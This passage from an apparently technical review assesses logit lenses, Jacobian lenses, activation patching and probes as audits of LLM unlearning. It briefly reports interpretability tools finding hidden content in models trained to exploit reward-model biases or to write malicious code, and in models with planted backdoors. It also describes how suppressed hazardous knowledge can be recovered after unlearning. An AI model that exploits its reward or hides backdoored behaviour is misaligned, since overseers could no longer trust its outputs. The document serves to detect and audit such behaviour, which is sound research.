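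This is stronger evidence than a low lens reading alone, because an attack on the model's replies also failed. In the GPT-J experiments, answers that had vanished from the lens came back when someone reworded the prompt. However, for the resistance tests, Hu and colleagues updated the model on each forget-set item separately, which is more thorough than the normal procedure and may be impractical for a large forget set.

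The other weakness is that the damage spread to nearby subjects. The model's MMLU score fell from 72% to 23% in computer security, which is about chance level, from 47% to 31% in virology, and by ten points in high-school biology. The overall MMLU loss was small because most of the benchmark's subjects have nothing to do with biology or security. FALCON seems to have disrupted the model's processing of a whole field, which would lower lens readings whether or not the individual facts remained in the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' free-form decoders recovered a good deal from models unlearned with RMU, which also scrambles hidden states, so it would be useful to try them on models unlearned with FALCON.

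### Models told to forget

Takashiro and colleagues' fine-tuned models are a useful comparison with these cases because their test results show that most of the knowledge remains. On held-out questions about real authors, the Llama 2 7B model replied "forgot" 85% of the time when the prompt marked the right answer as something to forget, and answered correctly 80% of the time when the prompt marked something else. The 13B model scored 100% and 80%.

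According to Takashiro and colleagues, the right answer appears in the middle layers and persists almost to the end, and "forgot" overtakes it only in the last layer. This is roughly the pattern the logit lens should show when a fact is purely suppressed, so auditors can compare other models against it.

The late switch seems to depend on earlier layers too, since the method performed worse when the researchers trained only the last layer than when they trained the whole model or added small trainable matrices to it. The earlier layers probably detect whether the marked word matches the answer, and the last layer uses the result to change the top prediction. The lens shows when the top prediction changes, but not which layers cause the change.

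### How far the results depend on method, layer and model

The training objective seems to matter most. In the ROME experiments on CounterFact, the model, editor and facts stayed the same, but the best lens attack recovered between 2.4% and 99.8% of the answers, depending on the objective. The recovery rate was 2.4% with the entropy objective, 25.4% when the edit lowered the probability of the true answer, and 37.7% when it replaced the answer with "dummy".

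The 99.8% came from edits that taught the model a specific false answer. A false answer is usually the same kind of thing as the true one, such as another country, so the middle layers may have kept promoting words of that kind, including the deleted answer. The objectives don't always rank in the same order, however, since false answers left fewer traces than "dummy" did on zsRE (45.1% against 59.1%).

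In the other studies, the logit lens tends to recover answers when unlearning trained only the model's replies, but usually not when it also trained the hidden states. This is partly because RMU and FALCON change the same states that the lens reads, so a low reading afterwards partly confirms that training met its objective. A high reading after training on replies alone is more informative, provided a retain-only model doesn't also give a high reading.

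Results depend on the layer partly because a change to one layer can't affect what the model computes before it. Given the same prompt, a model changed only at layer 9 has the same states as the original through layer 8. If the answer was readable at layer 8 in the original model, it will still be readable there after unlearning, however thorough the change at layer 9 was. An auditor who counts a readable answer at any layer would then report a trace that the rest of the network may no longer use. Knowing which layers the developer changed helps to avoid this mistake.

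The effect of unlearning also depends on the model, although most of the evidence for this comes from accuracy and not from the lens. Li and colleagues got their best results at layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and at layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM, an older multilingual model. In Qwen2.5 the best layer was 19, and even there the model answered about 16% of the chemistry questions correctly. When Hu and colleagues tuned RMU to preserve general ability in both Zephyr 7B and Yi-6B-Chat, it lowered biology accuracy to 34.5% on Zephyr but only to 50.8% on Yi. A lens result for a method on one model is therefore a poor guide to the method's effect on another.

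## Can a fact be present when the logit lens shows nothing?

After RMU or FALCON, the logit lens usually shows little of the forgotten answer. The fact may be gone, or it may still be in the hidden state in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

### Middle layers need not use the final layer's directions

The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same set of coordinate directions, or basis, as the final layer. This is the shared-basis assumption. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. An earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

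The assumption is doubtful even in models that have not undergone unlearning. Belrose and colleagues found that the further apart two layers of Pythia 12B are, the more their hidden states differ in their patterns of variation. On one prompt to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token.

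The lens also favours some words whatever the prompt. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities over a large sample of text differ from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits. An auditor who finds no trace of a fact in an unlearned model should therefore run the same prompts through the original model. If the lens shows nothing there either, its failure to show the fact after unlearning is not evidence that unlearning removed it.

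The Paris example shows how a change of basis can make the lens misleading. Before unlearning, the middle state was (1.5, 0.2), and the lens gave Paris a probability of 0.80. Suppose unlearning rotates every middle state by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The state is now (−0.2, 1.5), and the logits are −0.4 for Paris, 3.0 for Rome and −1.7 for "unknown". The lens now gives Rome a probability of 0.96 and Paris 0.03. The rotation has destroyed no information, because reversing it restores the state (1.5, 0.2) and the probability of 0.80 for Paris.

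However, the auditor has to know which rotation to undo. An auditor who could choose a new rotation for each question could turn any state towards Paris, even one from a model never trained on text about the Eiffel Tower. A fair correction has to be the same for every prompt and come from data that don't contain the answers.

### How unlearning displaces hidden states

With RMU, displacement is the aim. For a forget-set text with hidden state h at the chosen layer, training minimises

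|h − c u|²

where u is a random direction of length 1 and c sets how far along it the state should go. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post from July 2024, describes the result as flooding the residual stream with "junk". The post's remedy was to clear the junk out again during a run. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, this mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics and brought back a significant proportion of its hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. Some of the knowledge had therefore survived the displacement, while some stayed out of reach even afterwards.

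Normalisation makes such a state harder to read. If the junk is ten times as long as the rest of the state and points in an unrelated direction, the rest keeps only about a tenth of its former influence on the logits. In most current models, each attention and MLP block also normalises its input, so the junk probably makes the fact hard for later layers to use as well as hard to detect with the lens.

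Methods that train only the model's replies can also move hidden states, but perhaps in a more orderly way. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the average hidden states before and after unlearning. For most languages, this distance stayed about the same from layer to layer, while the distance between individual pairs of states grew with depth. They interpret this as a shift common to all the forgotten questions plus a question-specific change that grows in later layers. Chinese was an exception, since its common shift spiked sharply at intermediate layers.

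Ignoring normalisation, a common shift changes a given word's logit by the same amount for every question. It could push many right answers down the lens ranking at once, but an auditor who can estimate the shift can also subtract it. Xiang and colleagues did roughly this in the steering experiment that brought back about half of Qwen's lost answers.

### A learned map for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a correction before the usual decoding:

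logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l can undo a rotation or a stretch. The vector b_l supplies the average contribution of the skipped layers, which the logit lens assumes is zero. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, initialized to make no change. Belrose and colleagues trained them for 250 steps on general text to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The training data contain no labelled answers, so the tuned lens is less likely than an ordinary trained probe to learn facts of its own. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer of the Pythia models.

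An auditor can fit the map on the original model or on the unlearned one. Belrose and colleagues found that maps fitted to LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, almost as well as maps fitted to Vicuna itself. Maps may transfer less well to a model unlearned with RMU, because RMU is designed to displace hidden states and ordinary chat training is not.

Another problem is that the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, object that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to miss it and skip to the final answer. In an unlearned model, the final answer may be a refusal, and the tuned lens would then skip the forgotten fact.

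### Tracing the effect of the middle state

The Jacobian lens asks how a small change to the middle state would change the final state. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which the final state's i-th number moves, per unit, when someone slightly changes the middle state's j-th number. These effects vary with the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text. Because attention can carry information forward, the average covers effects at the same token position and at later ones:

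J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies the middle state by this matrix and then decodes as usual:

logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

If J_l is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens. For each prompt, fitting takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. After fitting, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

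The two corrections can disagree about a suppressed fact. Return to the rotated state (−0.2, 1.5), and suppose that the unlearned model's later layers turn it back by 90 degrees and then add the same (−1.3, −1.7) as before. The model still answers "unknown". If the later layers also behave this way on the text used for fitting, the three lenses give these readings:

| Lens | Vector it decodes | Paris | Rome | "unknown" |
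|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−0.2, 1.5) | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Tuned lens | (0.2, −1.5) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Jacobian lens | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The tuned lens captures both the rotation and the addition, so it reproduces the final answer. The Jacobian lens captures only the rotation, because the later layers add the same amount whatever the middle state is, and the derivative of a constant is zero. The contrast would be milder in a real model, because the layers that suppress an answer presumably act mostly on forget-set prompts, which are rare in general text.

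The same mismatch is a weakness of both corrections. RMU shifts the model's states on forget-set text but leaves its states on other text nearly unchanged, so a correction fitted on general text may not capture any of the shift that the auditor needs to undo.

The Jacobian lens has other limits. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, identify two approximations in it: it treats nonlinear layers as linear, and it uses one average for effects that differ between contexts. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are smaller in layers closer to the output, which would explain why the lens works badly in early layers. Yan and colleagues also prove that if hidden states followed a normal distribution, J_l would equal the slope of the best linear fit that uses the middle state to predict the average of the present and future final states. The Jacobian lens may therefore be more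 like a fitted map than its definition suggests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the lens's useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers reduce to the model's output.

### Do the corrected lenses find more?

The evidence is mixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two models trained to misbehave and found the kinds of hidden content an auditor would want to see. In a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

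Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They decoded the differences between each altered model's weights and the base model's, and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the rank after they combined the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. When they decoded differences between hidden states, it helped with only some backdoors. A refined version of the lens, which averages the effects separately over groups of similar states, improved the weight-based readings in all 12 settings.

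*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It copies states between models to find the layer by which a model has computed an answer. Llama 3.1 8B learned all of TOFU's authors, and a retain-only version learned all but 5% of them. For each token of a forgotten answer, the researchers ran the retain-only model on the question and the preceding part of the answer, then replaced its state at the last position with the original model's state from the same layer. The retain-only model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly on its own and all of them with a copied state.

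The retain-only model had never seen these authors, so the missing information must have come from the copied state. Success at the last layer would mean little, since only the final decoder comes after it. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the earliest layer at which copying worked and continued to work at every later layer. That layer varied widely from token to token.

Kim and colleagues then tested how well each lens could find the boundary without a retain-only model. They checked whether the lens gave the answer's token a higher logit in states beyond the boundary than in states before it. The plain logit lens separated the two groups better than either the tuned or the Jacobian lens. They conjecture that fitting lets the other lenses predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. The plain lens also needs no fitting, whereas fitting on 1,000 prompts took 14.17 GPU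 hours for the Jacobian lens and 0.06 for the tuned lens.

This is a good reason to use the logit lens to locate where an answer forms, but it isn't evidence that the lens is reliable after unlearning. Kim and colleagues ran the comparison on the original model, which still stated the facts and whose hidden states hadn't been altered by unlearning. The test also penalises a lens for detecting an answer early, which an auditor looking for faint traces might want it to do. They add that their results don't show that the logit lens is the best possible way to find the boundary.

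Their own unlearning method, TULIP, shows another way an answer can disappear from a lens reading. TULIP uses the logit lens to find the boundary for each token, then trains the normalised state at that layer to be at right angles to the answer's row of the unembedding matrix. This drives the answer's logit under the lens to zero. In the Paris example, the answer's row is (2, 0), so any state whose first number is zero would give a logit of zero, whatever its second number. Real states contain thousands of numbers, so clearing one direction leaves many others that could still hold traces of the fact.

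The model's outputs did change as intended. TOFU's statistical test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one trained only on the retained data (p = 0.89, and 0.81 on reworded questions). When Kim and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, the p-value fell to 0.30. They suspect that a change along a single direction is too narrow to survive such coarse rounding, although a p-value of 0.30 is still far from showing that the facts came back.

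### Using the original model's layers as the decoder

All these lenses replace the later layers with something simpler. An auditor can avoid that with activation patching between models, which passes the hidden state to real layers that can use it. Ordinary activation patching copies a state from one input to another within one model. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, instead kept the input the same and copied between models. They wanted to know why two fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B tracked objects described in a text better than the original did. Copying the output of one group of attention heads into the original was enough to raise its performance to theirs.

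Lee and colleagues built the Unlearning Depth Score, published in May 2026, on this idea. It uses three models, all of which receive the same question and the same correct answer:

1. The original model runs normally, and the auditor records the average log-probability it gives the tokens of the answer.
2. At one layer, the auditor replaces the original's states with those of the retain-only model, only at the positions that predict the answer's tokens. The original's remaining layers then finish the run. Call the drop in average log-probability D_ret.
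3. The auditor repeats the second step with the unlearned model's states and calls the drop D_unl.
4. After doing this for every layer, the auditor keeps only the layers where D_ret is above 0.05.

The erasure at layer l is then

E(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ret(l)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score for a question is the weighted average

Σ D_ret(l) · E(l) / Σ D_ret(l)

and the model's score is the average over questions, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased as far as in the retain-only model). This has the same form as the logit-lens score described earlier, so the two differ only in the decoder, which is either the unembedding matrix alone or all of the remaining layers followed by it.

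The retain-only baseline is necessary because the original model still contains the fact. The patch changes only the positions that predict the answer, so the original's state at the author's name is intact. In the Beats Music example, upper attention heads carry the owner's identity from the company's name to the final position. If the patch comes before heads like these act, they can retrieve the fact again, and the original will answer correctly even if the copied state did not contain it. Kim and colleagues copied states into a retain-only model for the same reason.

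Dividing by D_ret adjusts for this. At a layer where the original model can easily recover the fact later, even the retain-only states do little harm, so the layer gets a small weight or drops out. In a 16-layer Llama model, an average of 10.9 layers per question passed the threshold. Six of the 400 questions had no such layer, so Lee and colleagues left them out.

The adjustment may be incomplete. A retain-only model often predicts a different answer, and its states could push the original model towards that answer. The states of an unlearned model trained to refuse might contain no competing answer, so the original model could retrieve the right one more easily. D_unl would then be smaller than D_ret even if neither model's states contained the fact. This should matter less in the later layers, which usually have the most weight, because few attention heads remain to retrieve the answer.

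### Where the lens and patching disagree

Lee and colleagues examined one fictitious author who writes historical fiction. The unlearned model was trained with a version of "I don't know" training that teaches the model to prefer a refusal over the right answer. For some layers, the table gives each method's erasure figure for the phrase "historical fiction", followed by the log-probability losses, relative to the original model, from which that figure is calculated.

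| Layer | Lens: erasure | Patching: erasure | Lens: retain-only loss | Lens: unlearned loss | Patching: retain-only loss | Patching: unlearned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 0.838 | 0.088 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.299 | 0.299 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 1.713 | 0.436 |

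Over all qualifying layers, the logit lens gives the fact an erasure score of 0.801, while patching gives it 0.209. Copying the retain-only model's states into the original model at layer 13 caused a drop of 1.299, but copying in the unlearned model's states caused a drop of only 0.299. The original model's last two layers could still recover most of the answer from the unlearned model's state, even though the logit lens showed less of the answer there than in the retain-only model's state. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to displaced states, which the original model's remaining layers can realign but the fixed unembedding matrix cannot.

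At layer 13, the unlearned model's loss under the logit lens is 2.7 times that of a model that never learned about the author (2.465 / 0.926). Perfect erasure would make the two equal. Li and colleagues' chemistry readings overshot in the same way, and in both cases the overshoot is a sign that unlearning disturbed the states in some way other than removing the fact. Capping the ratio at 1 hides this, because it gives layer 13 the same perfect score as layer 9, where the two losses are equal.

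At the last layer the two methods have to agree, since only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it. A loss of 0.436 there means that each token of the answer keeps, on average, about 65% of its original probability, compared with 18% for the retain-only model. So once the model has received the question and the opening words of the answer, the fact is almost directly readable from its final state. The example shows that middle-layer lens readings can be badly wrong about erasure, but an auditor would have found this particular fact with the simpler test of checking only the last layer.

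### Tests on models with a known history

To see which measures can be trusted more generally, Lee and colleagues compared 20 of them on 60 small Llama models, half of which had trained on TOFU's forget set. For each measure they computed the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | What it examines | AUC |
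|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Hidden states, through patching | 0.971 |
| Truth ratio | Probabilities of true and false answers | 0.947 |
| Logit lens | Hidden states, through the final decoder | 0.927 |
| Fisher information | How sensitive the weights are to the forget set | 0.712 |
| Centred kernel alignment | Overall similarity of hidden states | 0.648 |

Of the 900 possible pairs with one model from each group, the lens ranks about 66 in the wrong order and patching about 26. Patching is better, but the lens is still useful. The lens is also a little worse than the truth ratio, which uses only the model's outputs.

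These 60 models differ in what they learned, and none is an example of successful or failed unlearning. The gap between 0.927 and 0.971 therefore can't show how often unlearning shifts hidden states enough for the logit lens to miss a fact that is still present. The low result for overall similarity does support the idea that hidden states can change a good deal without any change in the facts the model contains.

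Lee and colleagues also checked that the score rises in proportion to how much of the forget set a model has never seen. Models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of it scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000 at 1 billion parameters, and 0.101, 0.455 and 1.000 at 8 billion. The 100% models score 1 by construction because they supplied the baseline, but the other scores are close to the 0.1 and 0.5 expected from a proportional measure.

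The unlearned models were 150 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, made with eight methods at various settings. They tested how stable each measure was after rounding the weights to 4 bits or training the models on the forget set for one more pass. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the lens almost matched patching after rounding (0.959 against 0.968) and fell further behind after the extra training (0.812 against 0.900). The truth ratio scored only 0.234 after the extra training.

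Lee and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.77 for calling a fact erased, the score that best separated the 60 models with and without the knowledge. They used conventional tests of memorisation, privacy and general ability to pick the best model from each of eight methods. Six of the eight scored below the cut-off, including gradient difference at 0.515, NPO at 0.619 and RMU at 0.667. Plain "I don't know" training scored 0.251.

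An average like this can hide large differences between questions. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions with other kinds of answer, such as names and book titles, all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but does not contradict an author's name. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no, so this explanation is tentative.

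### When patching can miss a fact

All of these results come from TOFU, whose facts the models learned by fine-tuning, and the main comparison used a 1-billion-parameter model. The answers are short phrases, which the models receive in full, and Lee and colleagues leave open how patching would extend to long answers or multi-step reasoning. Patching is also slower than the lens, taking 184 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model compared with 26 for the lens.

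Outside a benchmark, there is usually no retain-only model to serve as a baseline. Lee and colleagues found that they could skip the baseline and average the drops from the unlearned states over all layers. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the average lacks the full score's scale, so an auditor can tell which of two models went further towards erasure but not whether either went far enough.

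Patching needs the original model, so it relies on another form of the shared-basis assumption. The logit lens assumes that two layers of one model use the same directions, whereas patching assumes that the same layer uses the same directions in both models. Suppose that unlearning rotated every middle state and that the unlearned model's later layers adapted to reverse the rotation. The original's later layers would receive (−0.2, 1.5) without having adapted to it, and might well decode it as Rome. Patching would then count the fact as erased even though the unlearned model could still use it. Junk from RMU could also disrupt the original's later layers, which would make D_unl large whether or not the fact was still there.

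A Jacobian lens refitted on the unlearned model would be more likely to find the fact despite the rotation, because it reflects that model's own later layers. Song and colleagues found that their Jacobian-lens results on TOFU models stayed stable when they refitted the lens after unlearning. Their measure of how often the lens finds a forgotten author had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score, so models with more readable traces tended to show less erasure under patching. This agreement makes it unlikely that displaced states regularly mislead either method on this benchmark, but one of the methods could still be wrong on individual models.

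## Can the logit lens show a fact the model does not hold?

The logit lens can also give a false positive, showing the right answer in a model that never learned the fact or has since lost it. This could lead a developer to reject an unlearning method that works. An auditor can't recognise a false positive from a single reading, because a right answer that appears by chance looks the same as one that comes from stored knowledge.

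### How the right answer turns up by accident

Some answers are easy to guess from the question. One TOFU question asks what the fictitious author Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The correct answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. TOFU's retain-only model had not trained on this answer, yet it generated a similar one, saying that Baku's "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere" appear in his work. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives this example and reports that the retain-only model often outputs forget-set information when asked directly. If the logit lens showed "culture" in an unlearned model, that would therefore be very weak evidence that the model still held the fact.

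A question that contains part of its own answer can also produce hits whether or not the model knows the fact, because in some models the lens often returns the input token, as Belrose and colleagues found. Auditors can avoid this by ignoring answer words that also appear in the question.

The lens may also rank an answer highly simply because it is a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. With the logit lens, most early predictions are tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, probably because there are tens of thousands of them. The paper concludes that early logit-lens predictions are hard to trust. Even so, any particular rare word is unlikely to appear by chance, so finding an unusual surname is stronger evidence than finding "yes".

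### Searching many layers

Suppose the lens has a 2% chance of showing the answer by accident at any one layer, and an auditor counts a hit at any of 20 layers. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one accidental hit would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of the questions would then count as hits in a model that holds none of the facts. If the auditor also read ten token positions per layer, and those were independent too, the rate would rise to 98%. Real layers aren't independent, because each one changes the residual stream only a little and neighbouring layers tend to show the same words. The true rate for 20 layers is probably between 2% and 33%.

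In a well-known example of this problem from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some spots in its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights, so that the network had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its hidden states still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold.

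A correction for the number of tests removes these false correlations. The simplest divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so an auditor who wants a 2% rate over 20 layers can allow only 0.1% per layer. This works no matter how closely the layers are related, but it makes faint traces harder to find.

It is usually better to choose the layers in advance. An auditor who tries several layers, list lengths and wordings on the audited facts, then reports the best combination, has run many tests without accounting for them. Auditors can avoid this by tuning these settings on other facts and fixing them before the audit begins.

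### Measuring the background rate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a harder problem, in which a random network produces the same well-above-chance result. Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this. The auditor needs a reference model, and for unlearning the best choice is the retain-only model, tested with the same questions, layers and scoring rule. That model can guess answers and repeat words from the prompt just as the unlearned model can, so its hit rate gives the background rate.

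Suppose the lens finds the answer to 75% of the questions in the original model, 30% in the unlearned model and 25% in the retain-only model. An auditor might conclude that 30% of the facts remain, but most of those hits would occur in a model that had never learned them. The share that remains is

residue = (unlearned − retain-only) / (original − retain-only) = (30 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 0.1

A score of 0 matches the retain-only model and 1 matches the original, as with Jeon and colleagues' information difference index. J-Access, Song and colleagues' Jacobian-lens score, uses the same formula. The rates for the unlearned, retain-only and original models must all come from the same questions. Song and colleagues leave out questions that the unlearned model answers openly, so they recalculate the other two models' rates on the remaining questions.

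The result can be quite uncertain. With 400 questions, the number in TOFU's largest forget set, 30% and 25% correspond to 120 and 100 hits. If we treat these as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 6 points, so the residue could range from −0.02 to 0.22. The formula also becomes unstable when the original model scores barely above the background, because it divides by a number close to zero.

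A residue of 0 doesn't guarantee privacy either. It means unlearning removed anything that training on the forget set had added to the reading, but people may still be able to get an easily guessed answer from the model.

### When no retain-only model exists

Outside benchmarks, auditors usually need another way to estimate the background rate. They can invent people whose names, countries and professions resemble those in the forget set, and ask the same questions about them. The model can't know the invented answers, so any hit is due to chance. Song and colleagues ran a similar check with authors the model had never seen, and their signal disappeared.

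Alternatively, the auditor can keep the real questions and count hits for decoys, which are wrong answers of the same type. If the right answers score 30% and the decoys 25%, the excess is again only 5 points. But the decoys must be as plausible as the right answers. A model that holds no facts about Elvin Mammadov would still assign a higher probability to Baku than to Lima as his home city, so using "Lima" as the decoy would underestimate the background.

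*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomised networks and partly trained checkpoints as references. A random network shows what the architecture and the search produce by themselves, but it lacks the learned associations needed to predict from the name that someone called Mammadov might come from Azerbaijan. A checkpoint saved just before the facts first appeared in training would be a much better reference, if the developer kept one.

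Any of these estimates can replace the retain-only rate in the formula, but the residue is then approximate. If the original model is also unavailable, the auditor can report how far the unlearned model is above the background, but not what share of the original signal remains.

### Readings below the background

If the unlearned model in the example had scored 5%, its residue would be (5 − 25) / 50 = −0.4. This would suggest remaining knowledge rather than especially thorough forgetting. A model that never learned a fact picks the right answer to a four-option question about a quarter of the time. A model that picks it only 2% of the time, while still choosing freely among the other three, must be distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones. Anyone who noticed the pattern could find the right answer by asking each question several times and picking the option the model never chooses.

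A reading well below the background is therefore also a trace, and setting negative scores to zero hides it. This does not apply if unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it no longer handles such questions normally, as may have happened in the chemistry experiments of Li and colleagues. The useful comparison is with equally plausible wrong answers. If the right answer consistently ranks below them, that is suspicious.

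### Probes that learn the answers themselves

Trained probes can extract more information than the logit lens because they can use directions in the hidden state that the unembedding matrix does not. They are also riskier, because researchers fit a probe to examples with known answers and the probe may learn those answers itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random tag everywhere it appeared. The model can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe should succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

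| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. High selectivity rules out the possibility that a probe succeeded by memorising a label for each word.

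*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it gives each word one fixed label, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb. It also objects that the best possible probe for the task only memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels are absent from hidden states. Its probe got 74% of the random labels right, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned relatively little by itself. One possible reason is that hidden states identify the word, which makes any label attached to the word easy to recover.

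An equivalent control task for an unlearning audit would give each forgotten author a random birthplace, then fit the probe on some questions about each author and test it on others. If the probe learned the random birthplaces as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones would be weak evidence that the model still holds them. Testing the probe on authors it was not fitted on also prevents it from succeeding by memorising each author's birthplace. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, makes a similar argument for skipping the control task when no word appears in both the training and test data.

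Neither precaution detects a probe that guesses birthplaces from names. A probe could learn from its training examples that names like Mammadov tend to go with Azerbaijan, then apply this to authors it hasn't seen. Random birthplaces don't follow any such pattern, so the probe would do badly on the control task and appear selective. Fitting the same probe to a retain-only model would reveal the guessing.

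### Three audits of unlearned models

Three studies from 2026 use trained probes to look for what unlearning leaves behind: Reisizadeh and colleagues (September), who use decoders; Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*; and Rupa and Andy, in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (May). They differ in what the probe predicts and in how well they guard against false alarms.

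| Study | What the probe predicts | Held-out data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | The words of the answer | 20% of forget-set questions | Original model; unlearned model's own outputs |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether a text is in the forget set | A separate test set | Model retrained without the forget set |
| Rupa and Andy | Whether the model has memorised a text | One text at a time | Shuffled labels; paraphrases; random network; model that never memorised |

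Only Reisizadeh and colleagues try to recover the facts themselves. They start each decoder as a copy of the unlearned model's own decoder and train it further on one layer's hidden states. For Llama 2 7B, the unembedding matrix has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 dimensions), but the questions about news articles supplied only 80 training examples. A decoder of that size could easily memorise 80 answers, so the held-out questions are essential.

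Testing on held-out questions doesn't rule out that the decoder supplies some of the facts itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting TOFU by question-answer pair rather than by author, so a decoder may have trained on other questions about the same person. It has also seen 320 TOFU answers, which could make it better at guessing the rest. The study doesn't report results for the same decoders on a retain-only model, although TOFU makes one easy to obtain, so it is unclear how much of the information they would have recovered from a model that never learned the facts. Some of it probably does come from the unlearned model, since Lee and colleagues found traces on the same benchmark using a retain-only baseline.

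Goel and colleagues did include that baseline. They fit one linear probe to the original model's final hidden layer and another to the unlearned model's, and require the two to make the same predictions. If L is the lowest average prediction error they can reach under that rule, measured in bits, and H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about whether a text belongs to the forget set, then

residual knowledge = H(Y) − L

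For a yes-or-no label, the measure can be at most 1 bit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. The retrained model scored 0.002, which shows that the measure can fall almost to zero when it should. This low score is also evidence against the idea that the probes only recognise the forgotten authors' names, because those names appear in the input to every model.

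The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. The original model trained on the forget and retain authors in the same way, so it isn't obvious what internal difference would set the forget authors apart. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. By definition, residual knowledge plus the knowledge that unlearning removed should equal the total in the original model, which can't depend on the unlearning method. But for Llama the sum is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU.

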